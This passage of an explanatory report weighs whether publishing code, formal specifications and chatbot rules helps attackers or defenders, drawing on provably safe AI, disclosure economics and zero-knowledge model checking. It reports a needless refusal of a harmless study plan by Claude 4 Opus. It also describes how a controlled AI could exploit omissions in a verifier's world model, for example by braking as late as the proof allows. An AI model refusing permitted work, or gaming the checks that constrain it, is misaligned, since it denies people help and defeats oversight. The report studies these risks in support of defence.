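Critics replied that hiding source code is pointless when AI can work from the compiled program. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the names and comments that help people understand it. A decompiler reconstructs an approximation of the source. A reader commenting on FOSS Force (2026), a news site about free software, expected AI to become so good at decompiling that practically all software would soon be open.

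That is a prediction, and the best-known opposing claim has no more evidence behind it. Huzaifa Ahmad, who runs the security company Hex Security, said open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. Claw Times, which repeats the figure from ZDNet, gives no data for it. Ahmad's company had an interest in the subject, and he had written a guest post for Cal.com's blog the day before the announcement.

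A fair test would give the same AI agent the same programs twice, once as source code and once compiled, and count the flaws it found each time. Neither claim rests on such a test, and the available evidence is indirect. In about a fifth of the attacks in CyberChainBench, thieves had only the smart contract's compiled program, so thieves can succeed without the source code. But the benchmark leaves out contracts that survived, so it can't show how much secrecy helped, and smart contracts are shorter than most commercial software.

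The TETRA researchers had to build tools to read the instructions of an unusual processor. An AI agent that could read those instructions directly would save much of that effort. But the researchers first had to decrypt the software, because a decompiler is useless on encrypted code. Attackers can skip that step if a vendor compiles its program without encrypting it.

Another problem with the argument about compiled programs is that most Cal.com customers use a service that runs on the company's own computers. Their browsers receive some of the code, but the part that checks permissions and stores bookings stays on the server. An outsider has no compiled copy of that part to analyse, so he has to look for flaws by probing the live service, where the company may notice him. Closing the code of a hosted service can therefore stop outsiders from searching it for flaws locally, which closing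 the code of a radio can't do.

Closing Cal.com's source code doesn't completely stop attackers from studying it. Anyone who copied the old code still has it, and Cal.diy remains available as a rough model of the product. Attackers can search either privately and then try any flaws they find on the live service. Pumfleet says the production code had already diverged considerably from the public code, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data, which lowers the odds that an old flaw still works. According to Claw Times, business customers who run their own copies will still get access to the private code, so the company has to trust them not to leak it.

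### What others did

The day after the announcement, Pumfleet wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead." FOSS Force reported the remark and doubted that hiding the code would work as well as the company hoped. The It's FOSS article argued that defenders can use AI too, citing the testing of the Linux kernel. It also asked whether security was the real reason or an excuse for a business decision. Pumfleet's post doesn't answer that question, because it is consistent with either motive.

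Other organisations put their effort into reviewing open code. WhyOps reports that in March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to strengthen open-source security. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty but kept its code open. Apple published its verified encryption code a month after Cal.com's decision, but few companies with a large web application could afford such proofs.

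None of this shows yet which choice is safer. Pumfleet's post sets no target, such as fewer successful attacks or faster repairs, by which outsiders could judge the closure. A drop in publicly reported flaws could mean that the product has improved or that fewer people can examine it. TETRA had very few published flaws for 25 years because few people could examine it.

The loss of outside help is easier to see. The investment research firm Sacra's note *Cal.com alienating its developer community* lists about 45,000 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) and more than 13,000 copies for Cal.diy. People are evidently still interested in the code, but volunteers' contributions to Cal.diy no longer directly improve the product that Cal.com sells. The company now has to find, or pay others to find, flaws that volunteers might have reported for free. It can use the same AI tools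 as attackers and give those tools the full source code, which is an advantage as long as it keeps searching.

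## AI systems: open world models and published rules of behaviour

Cal.com hid its code because AI could search it for flaws. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making AI systems themselves more open to inspection. An AI system in a safety-critical job would act only on outputs that a program had checked against a mathematical model of the world, and outsiders could examine both the proof and its assumptions. This is still mostly a research plan. Chatbot developers already publish simpler written rules for how their models should behave, and researchers have searched one set for faults.

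### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI's output against both and issues a certificate, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI can be a black box, because the verifier checks only its output.

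Suppose an AI plans the invented drone's flights. The world model describes the drone's speed, brakes and sensor error, and the specification forbids crossing the fence. The AI may propose any flight, but the drone flies it only if the verifier finds a proof that it meets the specification. Without the world model, the verifier could check that a command was well formed but not where the drone would end up.

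Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. These examples come from near the two ends of their scales:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A formal statement of everything people might want, in every situation |
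| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

### Who gets to read the model

Checking a finished proof takes only a few hundred lines of code, so a regulator can do it without trusting the developer. Judging whether the world model is true is much harder and requires someone to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, which regulators and the public can then challenge. They also hope that rival companies or states could check each other's systems without much trust, as the parties to some nuclear treaties do.

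More people can read an open world model, and one of them may know something it leaves out, such as that a drone's brakes are weaker in the rain. An attacker can read it too. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), her plan for a British research programme on AI systems that use such models, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. Klein said much the same about seL4.

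A regulator could also audit the model in private, much as DARPA's hired attackers read Boeing's helicopter code. Ammann wants research on certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. Such a certificate could show that a proof is valid for a hidden model, but not that the real brakes deliver 5 m/s².

Some world models would be dangerous to publish even if they were perfect. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a machine that makes DNA and rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

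### When the adversary searches the model

In an online debate about provably safe AI, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, warned that powerful AI adversaries will look for weaknesses in the model behind a design and "try to exploit them". He wrote that weak models often suffice against ordinary human attackers, but not against these AI adversaries. In one of his examples, engineers have good models of how a steel beam bends, but those models stop applying if an adversary has altered how the beam was made. Row-hammer attacks exploit the same kind of gap between model and physical object in memory chips.

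Omohundro separates uncertainty that an adversary can't affect from uncertainty that he can. Ordinary probability is enough for the first kind. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But an adversary who finds a situation where the model is wrong can try to create that situation. The chance of an error at that step may then be close to 1, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit. ALVIE's guarantee for the Sancus processor had a similar weakness.

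The adversary may also be the AI that the system is supposed to control. In Omohundro's version, the AI has to supply a proof along with its plan, so it needs to know the world model. It could exploit an error in the model without hostile intent. The drone's model left out the 2 m that the drone travels between sensor readings. An AI told to save time would brake as late as the proof allowed, and the drone would pass the fence because of the omission. Keeping the model from the public does not reduce this risk, since it affects only outside attackers, who might search the model for the same error.

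Omohundro proposes modelling the layer below as well, such as the electrical behaviour of the memory chip, and designing systems so that their owners can update the models. He also wants the infrastructure to detect attempts to push it into conditions that its models don't cover.

### Can the model be accurate enough?

One critic in the debate argued that engineers can estimate how likely a drone is to crash, but that an estimate is not a guarantee. Another offered to bet that one of the proposed projects would fail, partly because graphics processors use different number formats and don't always give the same result. Rounding errors had already falsified some robustness certificates for image classifiers. Omohundro declined the bet, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. He also replied that a proof can use a range certain to contain the result instead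 of predicting the exact value.

He also argued that physicists' basic theories already cover everything in ordinary life, and that an adversary would find it extremely hard to create the energies at which they might fail. That is probably true, but engineers use simplified models of a power grid rather than modelling it from its elementary particles, and an adversary would attack the simplified models.

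In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains that the world models AI developers build today predict well but seldom come with stated assumptions or limits on where they apply. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how worsening sensors affect a car's safety. Publishing such a model could help attackers more than auditors, because anyone can run it to look for errors, but auditors have no stated assumptions to read.

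Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to doubts about the accuracy of world models. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and in a world model those beliefs are at least written down. The second answer is the weakest, because a model inside an AI may be impossible for people to build or check.

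Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies that the model has to be sound but needn't be exact. Suppose the drone's deceleration on a given day is known only to be between 4 and 5 m/s². In the worst case the drone needs 12.5 m to stop, so with a sensor error of up to 2 m it should brake when the reading is 14.5 m. The proof then holds in dry and wet weather, but the drone has to brake 2.5 m earlier than if its deceleration were always 5 m/s². An attacker who can reduce the deceleration to 3 m/s² still defeats the proof, because the drone would then need almost 17 m to stop.

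Ammann accepts that this approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, and that it wouldn't work for chatbots. Her programme plan also includes monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues would have a backup controller take over when the two differ. A monitor could detect that the drone was braking weakly, but the drone could still stop in time only if it had extra stopping distance.

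### Takeovers that a proof rules out

Security engineers ordinarily have to anticipate every way an attacker might take over a program. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* explains why a proof can make this unnecessary, using the example of a service that adds positive numbers and is specified to output only positive numbers. An attacker who could run code inside the service could make it output zero. That would break the specification, so a valid proof that the service meets its specification also proves that no such attack exists.

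The argument works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could do. The specification doesn't have to list the attacks, so publishing it doesn't give anyone such a list. The protection comes from the proof and would exist even if the developer kept the proof secret. Publishing the proof lets customers confirm that the protection exists.

As with any proof, the conclusion applies only to the modelled machine. The essay also concedes that specifications can miss secrets leaking through timing, which seL4's proofs did not cover, and that nobody can yet prove in advance that a learned component won't surprise its designers.

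### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas in the sources for this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

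The programme has since given up part of that aim. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he now expected AI to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million to software tools. Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

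The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs together, with cybersecurity as the first application. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects continue. The team on one of them has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

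The tools will be open source or under similarly permissive licences by default, so that others can examine and reuse them. The applications may contain proprietary or sensitive parts. A power company could therefore use the public tools to write a private model of its own grid. ARIA has not decided whether world models should be public, and leaves the choice to each project.

A full release would reveal more than the releases of Sancus or libcrux, because the tools are meant to keep the whole history of a proof, including dead ends. They are also meant to store certificates so that agents can retrieve counterexamples when a certificate fails. AI agents could learn from this record, but an attacker with a copy could also see which designs had failed and check whether the final version still contained a related weakness.

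ARIA also funds adversarial testing. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for teams that attack them. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

### Rules that a chatbot should follow

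Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. Rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets are at level 2. Companies that make language models already publish such rules, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents in training, for instance by having one model judge another's answers against them.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in such rules by creating situations in which two good principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to satisfy both values, then two more versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. In one scenario,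 a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will save 50% on IT costs.

This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. The team gave them to twelve models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. For every scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored the answers. The team calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the scenario's two values and used the larger as the measure of disagreement. If six models score 1 and six score 4 on that value, the disagreement is 1.5, the lowest figure the team counted as high.

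In a subset of 300,000 distinct scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

### Did disagreement predict faults?

If a rule is clear, models trained on it should behave alike, so disagreement may mean the rule is unclear. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of the five OpenAI models with the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole document and voted on each answer. An answer failed if the majority found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was ambiguous.

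| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. When five models give very different answers, at least one is likely to be acceptable, so if all five fail, the rules may not allow any answer. All five failed 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample. In a finer comparison, the rate rose from 0.7% of the scenarios with little disagreement to 9.7% of those with the most.

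Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which scenarios to read first, but it doesn't reliably show whether the rules are at fault in any one of them. Even in the group with the most disagreement, all five models failed in only 9.7% of scenarios, though this would have been 49.4% if one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. Even when all five models fail, the reason may be that they are bad at following a clear rule, so the team had to read examples to find out whether the rules were at fault.

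### Contradictions and gaps

In some of those examples, the rules contradicted each other. The Model Spec tells models to assume users have good intentions and also to avoid giving harmful help. For some requests with both a legitimate and a risky use, the judges found that answering broke one rule and refusing broke the other.

Other rules were ambiguous. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both had broken the rule to keep an objective point of view, but the document doesn't define what an objective view of that question is. The judges also interpreted rules differently. When a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false, while Anthropic's judge rejected it because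 leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate.

The rules also had gaps that allowed answers of very different quality. Several models refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence. Some also suggested safe ways to get protection and others offered nothing more, but all of them complied with the rules. Where the rules left room for choice, models often followed their developers' habits. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, and OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. Wi-Fi manufacturers had also filled the gaps in their standard in different ways.

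The method can miss a fault when all the models behave alike. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a conflict, because models should also present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion under the Model Spec. The text equally allows the reading that the models correctly put factual accuracy first.

### What a search of prose can establish

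Anyone can replay a model checker's counterexample and get the same result, and in SWE-PROOF a verifier determined whether a wrong program met the specification. A search of prose rules can also find contradictions and gaps that a careful reader would recognise, but another reader may dispute them, because no program can determine whether an answer has, for example, "an objective point of view".

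A fault in the rules also doesn't show what a model will do. A verified program must satisfy its specification in every modelled run, but a language model only learns from its rules, so it may behave sensibly when they conflict and may also break rules that are clear. Somebody has to query the model to find out. Zhang and colleagues collected nearly five million answers from twelve models, all of which are available only as online services. An attacker can read the rules privately, but a search on that scale would run on the developers' own computers, and the developers could notice it.

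Publication clearly helped the researchers. They found disagreements among Anthropic's models too, including a needless refusal by Claude 4 Opus, which rejected a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan, apparently because of an overcautious safety filter. But without detailed public documents, they couldn't check whether Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's models followed those companies' rules. OpenAI had published the most and so received the most criticism. The study had three authors from Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

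## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI published its rules, so researchers could report contradictions for it to fix. But an attacker who finds a fault in a published specification has no reason to report it. Two models from the early 2000s help predict whether publication will help attackers or defenders more. Ross Anderson worked out how quickly each side finds flaws, and Peter Swire compared what each side learns from a disclosure.

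### Why openness can cancel out

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argues that, under certain assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. He starts from research on how software becomes more reliable with testing. Testers find the obvious flaws in minutes and the obscure ones only after months, so progress slows. A large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it can run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures.

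Suppose testers come across flaw i at an average rate of Eᵢ per hour, and developers remove it as soon as they do. The chance that the flaw is still there after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up all the flaws, the expected number found in the next hour is

Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

Testers have already found most of the flaws with high rates, and those with very low rates add almost nothing, so most of the total comes from flaws that take roughly t hours to find. K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

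Now suppose nobody has the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. The testers' t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours with the code, so more flaws survive. But the attacker also works λ times more slowly, so he finds flaws at a rate of

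(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

He would do exactly as well if everything were open. The table shows the results for K = 10, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, and includes two cases in which only one side has the design.

| Who has the design | What the testing is worth | Flaws the attacker finds per hour | His average time to a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 10/10,000 = 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
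| Neither side | 2,000 hours | (10/2,000)/5 = 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| Only the testers | 10,000 hours | (10/10,000)/5 = 0.0002 | 5,000 hours |
| Only the attacker | 2,000 hours | 10/2,000 = 0.005 | 200 hours |

A private specification usually belongs in the third row, because the developers who wrote it can use it and the attacker can't. Anderson argues that this supports secrecy less strongly than it seems to, because outsiders do most of the testing and, like the attacker, work without the design. A commercial product may have a few dozen testers inside the company and tens of thousands outside it.

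His formula also shows how much outside help publication has to attract. If developers test for h hours with the design and friendly outsiders test for u hours without it, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of K/(λh + u). After publication, the rate is K/(h + u). To make up the difference, outsiders have to test for another (λ − 1)h hours.

In the example, that comes to 40,000 hours. This would add only 0.4% to the testing of a product that outsiders already test for ten million hours, but it might be more time than anyone will ever spend testing a research processor or a drone with few users.

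These figures are only a rough guide for verified software, because Anderson's statistics require a large number of flaws and a well-verified component may have only a few or none.

### Conditions that break the balance

The calculation also assumes that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. Anderson didn't think real systems behaved this way. He compared his result with a theorem in economics that any well-behaved auction should raise the same amount of money in ideal conditions. When European governments auctioned radio spectrum, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Economists could still use the theorem to work out which conditions to examine.

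Publication most often helps attackers more than defenders when flaws are repaired slowly. IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software only the eighth time someone reported it. Customers also put off installing patches for fear of stopping a critical system. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks exploited flaws that already had a patch.

Eric Rescorla concluded from such delays that disclosing and fixing a flaw may do more harm than good. If a program has a great many unrelated flaws, removing one hardly makes it safer, while every computer without the patch becomes easy to attack. Some economists argued instead for faster disclosure or greater liability for vendors.

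The disagreement depends partly on whether vendors would fix anything without pressure, and Anderson had seen several that wouldn't. His team once told a vendor about an attack nine months before publishing it, and the vendor spent that whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and increased the risk of a first attack. That harm might still be acceptable if the publicity led vendors to make repairs they would otherwise have put off.

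Attackers may also put in more effort than defenders. Anderson says that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the product. In the early 1990s, Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer get it legally, so they put great effort into breaking the encryption.

There may also be too few defenders in the places that matter. Volunteers mostly fix whatever annoys them, so they are unlikely to study Linux's smart-card drivers as closely as a hostile government might. Anderson compares the defenders to a sheriff who has to guard every bank while the bandits choose which one to rob.

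An attacker also needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, so anyone searching will find one about every 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having removed the one an attacker finds is about one in a thousand.

A valid proof changes these odds because it rules out every flaw of a certain kind, so nobody has to find them one by one. DARPA's hired attackers faced this situation in the HACMS programme. But if an assumption of the proof is false, an attacker may need only that one error.

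Some exceptions favour defenders. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Secrecy can also leave a family of flaws undiscovered. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry studied the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective by the time he wrote.

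### Swire's four cases

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, wanted to reconcile the cryptographers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his 2004 article of that name, he asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, which the last column of the table below applies to specifications.

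| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A specification that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | One whose developers have already searched it and can still repair the system |
| Military | High | Low | The drone's sensor tolerance, if the operator can't increase the safety margin |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new counterexample that affects several manufacturers |
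| Public domain | Low | Low | One that both sides have studied for years |

Disclosure does little for defenders in the military case because an army can identify its own people and order them to improve their defences. A software company may have millions of customers it can't identify or give orders to. If it tells them how to repair a flaw, attackers will also find out.

Swire's scales run only from low to high, and even a rating that rough can be hard to judge. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack argues that defenders tend to underestimate what attackers learn, citing the example of someone who says "that'll take them weeks to figure out." He also points out that attackers trade information among themselves, and that defenders don't know how well this underground market works. Disclosure does little harm if attackers already have the information, but a defender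 can rarely be sure that they do.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of his theory of when secrecy works, gives the example of a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser walking down a path at night falls in because he doesn't know the pit is there. If he escapes or warns his friends, it won't work again. The value of a secret therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another.

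Once intruders know where the pits are, a defender can surprise them again by filling in the old pits and digging new ones. The equivalent for a computer system is changing a password, but changing a design is usually too slow. Hidden cameras stay useful for longer than pits because an intruder may never find out that he was recorded.

Swire imagines a program with twelve ways to break in. Eleven of them have traps that permanently freeze the program. An attacker with one chance will probably fail, but one who can make copies can try every route. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected on the mailing list Full Disclosure that he wouldn't need several copies, because he could run the same program as often as he liked.

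Swire replied that some programs run on somebody else's computer, where the attacker has only occasional access, as with Cal.com's hosted service.

Someone with a full verification model can test attacks on it in private, so the first attack the defender sees may be the attacker's thousandth attempt. Keeping the model secret therefore helps most when the real target is hard to reach and a failed attempt is expensive or conspicuous, as with the invented drone. It helps least when anyone can buy the product and experiment with it.

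### Deciding whether to publish a specification

The two models suggest checking whether developers have finished their own search for flaws, whether they can repair the flaws others find, and whether attackers could rebuild the specification themselves.

If developers publish a specification before they have searched the system for flaws and repaired them, they risk attackers using a flaw before it is fixed. Anderson's balance assumes that each discovery leads to an immediate repair, but an outsider who finds a flaw has to report it, and the developers then have to repair the product and distribute the new version. An attacker can use the same flaw in the meantime. Publishing after the repairs avoids most of this risk for the flaws that the developers found. For the others, the risk depends on how quickly the developers can respond.

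*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research encourages misuse, explains why disclosure usually works well for ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it. The paper contrasts these flaws with one in master-key systems. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using a master-key system.

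Many verified systems are more like the locks than the ordinary software. Developers often can't change a smart contract like Balancer's, and a processor's timing is built into the chip. If outsiders find a flaw in such a product, its owners can only add a safeguard around it, accept the risk or stop using it. Publication still helps owners who have one of these options. It is most valuable before anyone has manufactured or deployed the product, when flaws are easy to fix and there is nothing to attack.

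How much publication helps attackers also depends on what they could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that it most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An intelligence agency could probably rebuild a formal model without the publication, and a petty thief couldn't use one, so the people to worry about are those in between, such as a criminal who can run a model checker but wouldn't spend six months modelling the payment-card standard.

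Anderson's λ doesn't describe the work of rebuilding a model very well. λ represents a slowdown throughout the search, whereas an attacker spends six months rebuilding the model only once. That delay deters somebody planning a short search but matters less to somebody planning a long one. The protection also ends as soon as anyone who has rebuilt the model shares it, as happened with TETRA's algorithms.

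Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, all of them would publish, even when it would be better if they all held back. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

### What cheap AI search changes

Suppose AI tools let both sides do 100 times as much testing per hour. If the developer in the earlier example repeats the 10,000 hours of testing with the new tools, the attacker still needs 1,000 hours to find a flaw, because he searches 100 times faster but flaws are 100 times harder to find. If the developer relies on the old tests, the attacker needs only ten hours. AI is therefore most dangerous for systems whose developers have published a specification and stopped testing.

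The effect on λ is harder to predict. An agent that can read manuals and compiled code may rebuild a model quickly, which would make secrecy less useful. But an agent can also run a published formal model directly in a model checker, without first translating a prose standard, which would make publication more useful to attackers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Either way, a defender who expects attackers to need weeks should check whether that estimate assumes a human reader.

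Repairs are unlikely to speed up as much as searches. In the CyberChainBench experiments, agents were worse at repairing smart contracts than at attacking them, and someone still has to install even a perfect patch on a police car's radio. Agents may also be able to work out what a patch fixed by comparing the program before and after it, which would give customers less time to install the patch.

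AI also lowers the cost of the friendly testing that publication is supposed to attract, so 40,000 hours of human work may no longer be the right measure. But a developer can buy this testing privately before releasing anything, so finding flaws becomes a weaker reason to publish a specification. Publication still lets outsiders check a safety claim without trusting the developer, though cryptographers have recently found a way to allow some of this checking without releasing the system.

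### Proving a property of a hidden system

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, May 2026) applies this to verification, with a method that lets a developer convince a customer that a secret system has a public property. Earlier tools, including one for theorems in Lean, could hide a proof but required the theorem to be public, so they couldn't hide a system that the theorem described.

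The developer publishes four things: a commitment, a property, a certificate and a proof.

The commitment is a short string calculated from the secret system M and a random number r:

c = Com(M; r)

Nobody can tell from the string c what the system M is, and the developer can't later claim that c stood for another system. The random number r stops outsiders from guessing a system and checking whether it produces c. The developer can later reveal M and r to show which system c stood for.

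The property might be that a radio never waits forever for a reply. Suppose a simple radio has four states. It is waiting in states 3, 2 and 1, and it has finished in state 0.

The certificate shows why the property holds. Here, every move from a waiting state must lead to a state with a lower number. The numbers are whole and can't fall below zero, so the radio can make at most three moves before it stops waiting. Verification researchers call such a numbering a ranking function.

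To check the certificate directly, the customer would have to see the radio's moves. Instead, both sides list the moves that would break the rule. With four states there are 16 conceivable moves, including staying put, and six of them are forbidden:

3→3, 2→2, 2→3, 1→1, 1→2, 1→3

The proof shows that the hidden radio can't make any of these six moves. The developer constructs a polynomial that equals 1 for each move the radio can make and 0 for each move it can't, commits to it, and then proves that it equals 0 at the six forbidden points. The customer can check the proof without seeing the polynomial and learns nothing from it about the other ten moves, such as whether the radio can go from 3 to 2 or jump from 3 to 0.

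### How long the proof takes

Listing moves becomes impractical for larger systems because the number of possible moves grows with the square of the number of states. Berrang and colleagues therefore developed another method for systems whose rules are linear inequalities between whole numbers, such as "the counter is at most 3".

Suppose a secret rule requires x ≤ 3 and the system would break the certificate only if x ≥ 5. Rewriting the second inequality as −x ≤ −5 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so no x satisfies both. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them produces a contradiction like this one. The developer proves that it knows such a combination without revealing the combination or the secret rule. A real system needs hundreds or thousands of these proofs, and the software combines much of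 the work into one calculation.

The team tested both methods on a cloud server with 32 processors and 64 GB of memory. Each cell below gives the time for preparation, for the proof and for checking it.

| System | States | Listing moves | Using inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection, with retries | About 780 | 1 min, 6 s, 0.6 s | 4 s, 1 min, 10 s |
| Requesting a network address | About 3,600 | 34 min, 1 min, 38 s | 47 s, 25 min, 3 min |
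| The same, with longer waits | About 2 million | Not run, since smaller versions had exceeded 2 hours | 47 s, 25 min, 3 min |
| Four programs taking turns | About 320 | 1 min, 0.7 s, 0.3 s | 4 min, 68 min, 8 min |

The inequality method took as long for 3,600 states as for 2 million, because its running time depends on the number of conditions to prove. The four programs taking turns have few states but need 13,746 conditions, and with five programs the method ran out of memory. These times are short enough for a small protocol or controller, but the prototype is far from able to hide something as complicated as seL4.

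A system may still be safe if the method doesn't produce a proof. The method that lists moves also depends on public parameters generated from a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so several parties normally create the parameters together, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share of the number.

A dishonest developer could also commit to a harmless model and sell something else. The commitment makes this fraud riskier, because after an accident a court or regulator could order the developer to reveal the committed model and compare it with the product.

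### When the property gives the system away

Berrang and colleagues warn that the cryptography protects only the commitment and the proof. The property and the certificate are public, and in an extreme case either could determine the whole system. A property that stated exactly what the radio does after every event would be a copy of the design. The developer has to choose a property and certificate that don't reveal too much, and there is no systematic way to do this yet.

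One of the team's own examples shows how much a certificate can reveal. It concerns a program that opens a connection, waits for a reply and tries again after a random delay. While the program is waiting, its certificate assigns it the number

513 − 256 × (attempts so far) + (time left to wait)

The proof that the program can't wait forever relies on a number that falls by one with every tick of the clock. Each new attempt subtracts 256 and the new delay adds back at most 255, so the number falls then too. The proof also shows that no single delay lasts more than 255 ticks and that the program waits for at most 768 ticks altogether. An attacker who wants to make the program give up now knows how long to block the replies.

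The drone has a worse problem. Its proof relies on the sensor being wrong by no more than 2 m. If that assumption is part of the hidden model, the public learns only that the drone never crosses the fence in a model that nobody can inspect. A customer has no way of knowing whether the model allows for a faulty sensor. The developer could move the assumption into the public property:

**G**(sensor error ≤ 2 m) ⇒ **G**(distance ≥ 0)

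Publishing the assumption behind a guarantee shows customers what the guarantee depends on, but it also gives an attacker the figure he needs. Although a zero-knowledge proof can hide how a system works, it can't keep an assumption from attackers while letting the public judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

### Four forms of release

Developers can also choose who sees a specification and when. The table compares a full release with the alternatives.

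| Form of release | What outsiders can check | What attackers learn |
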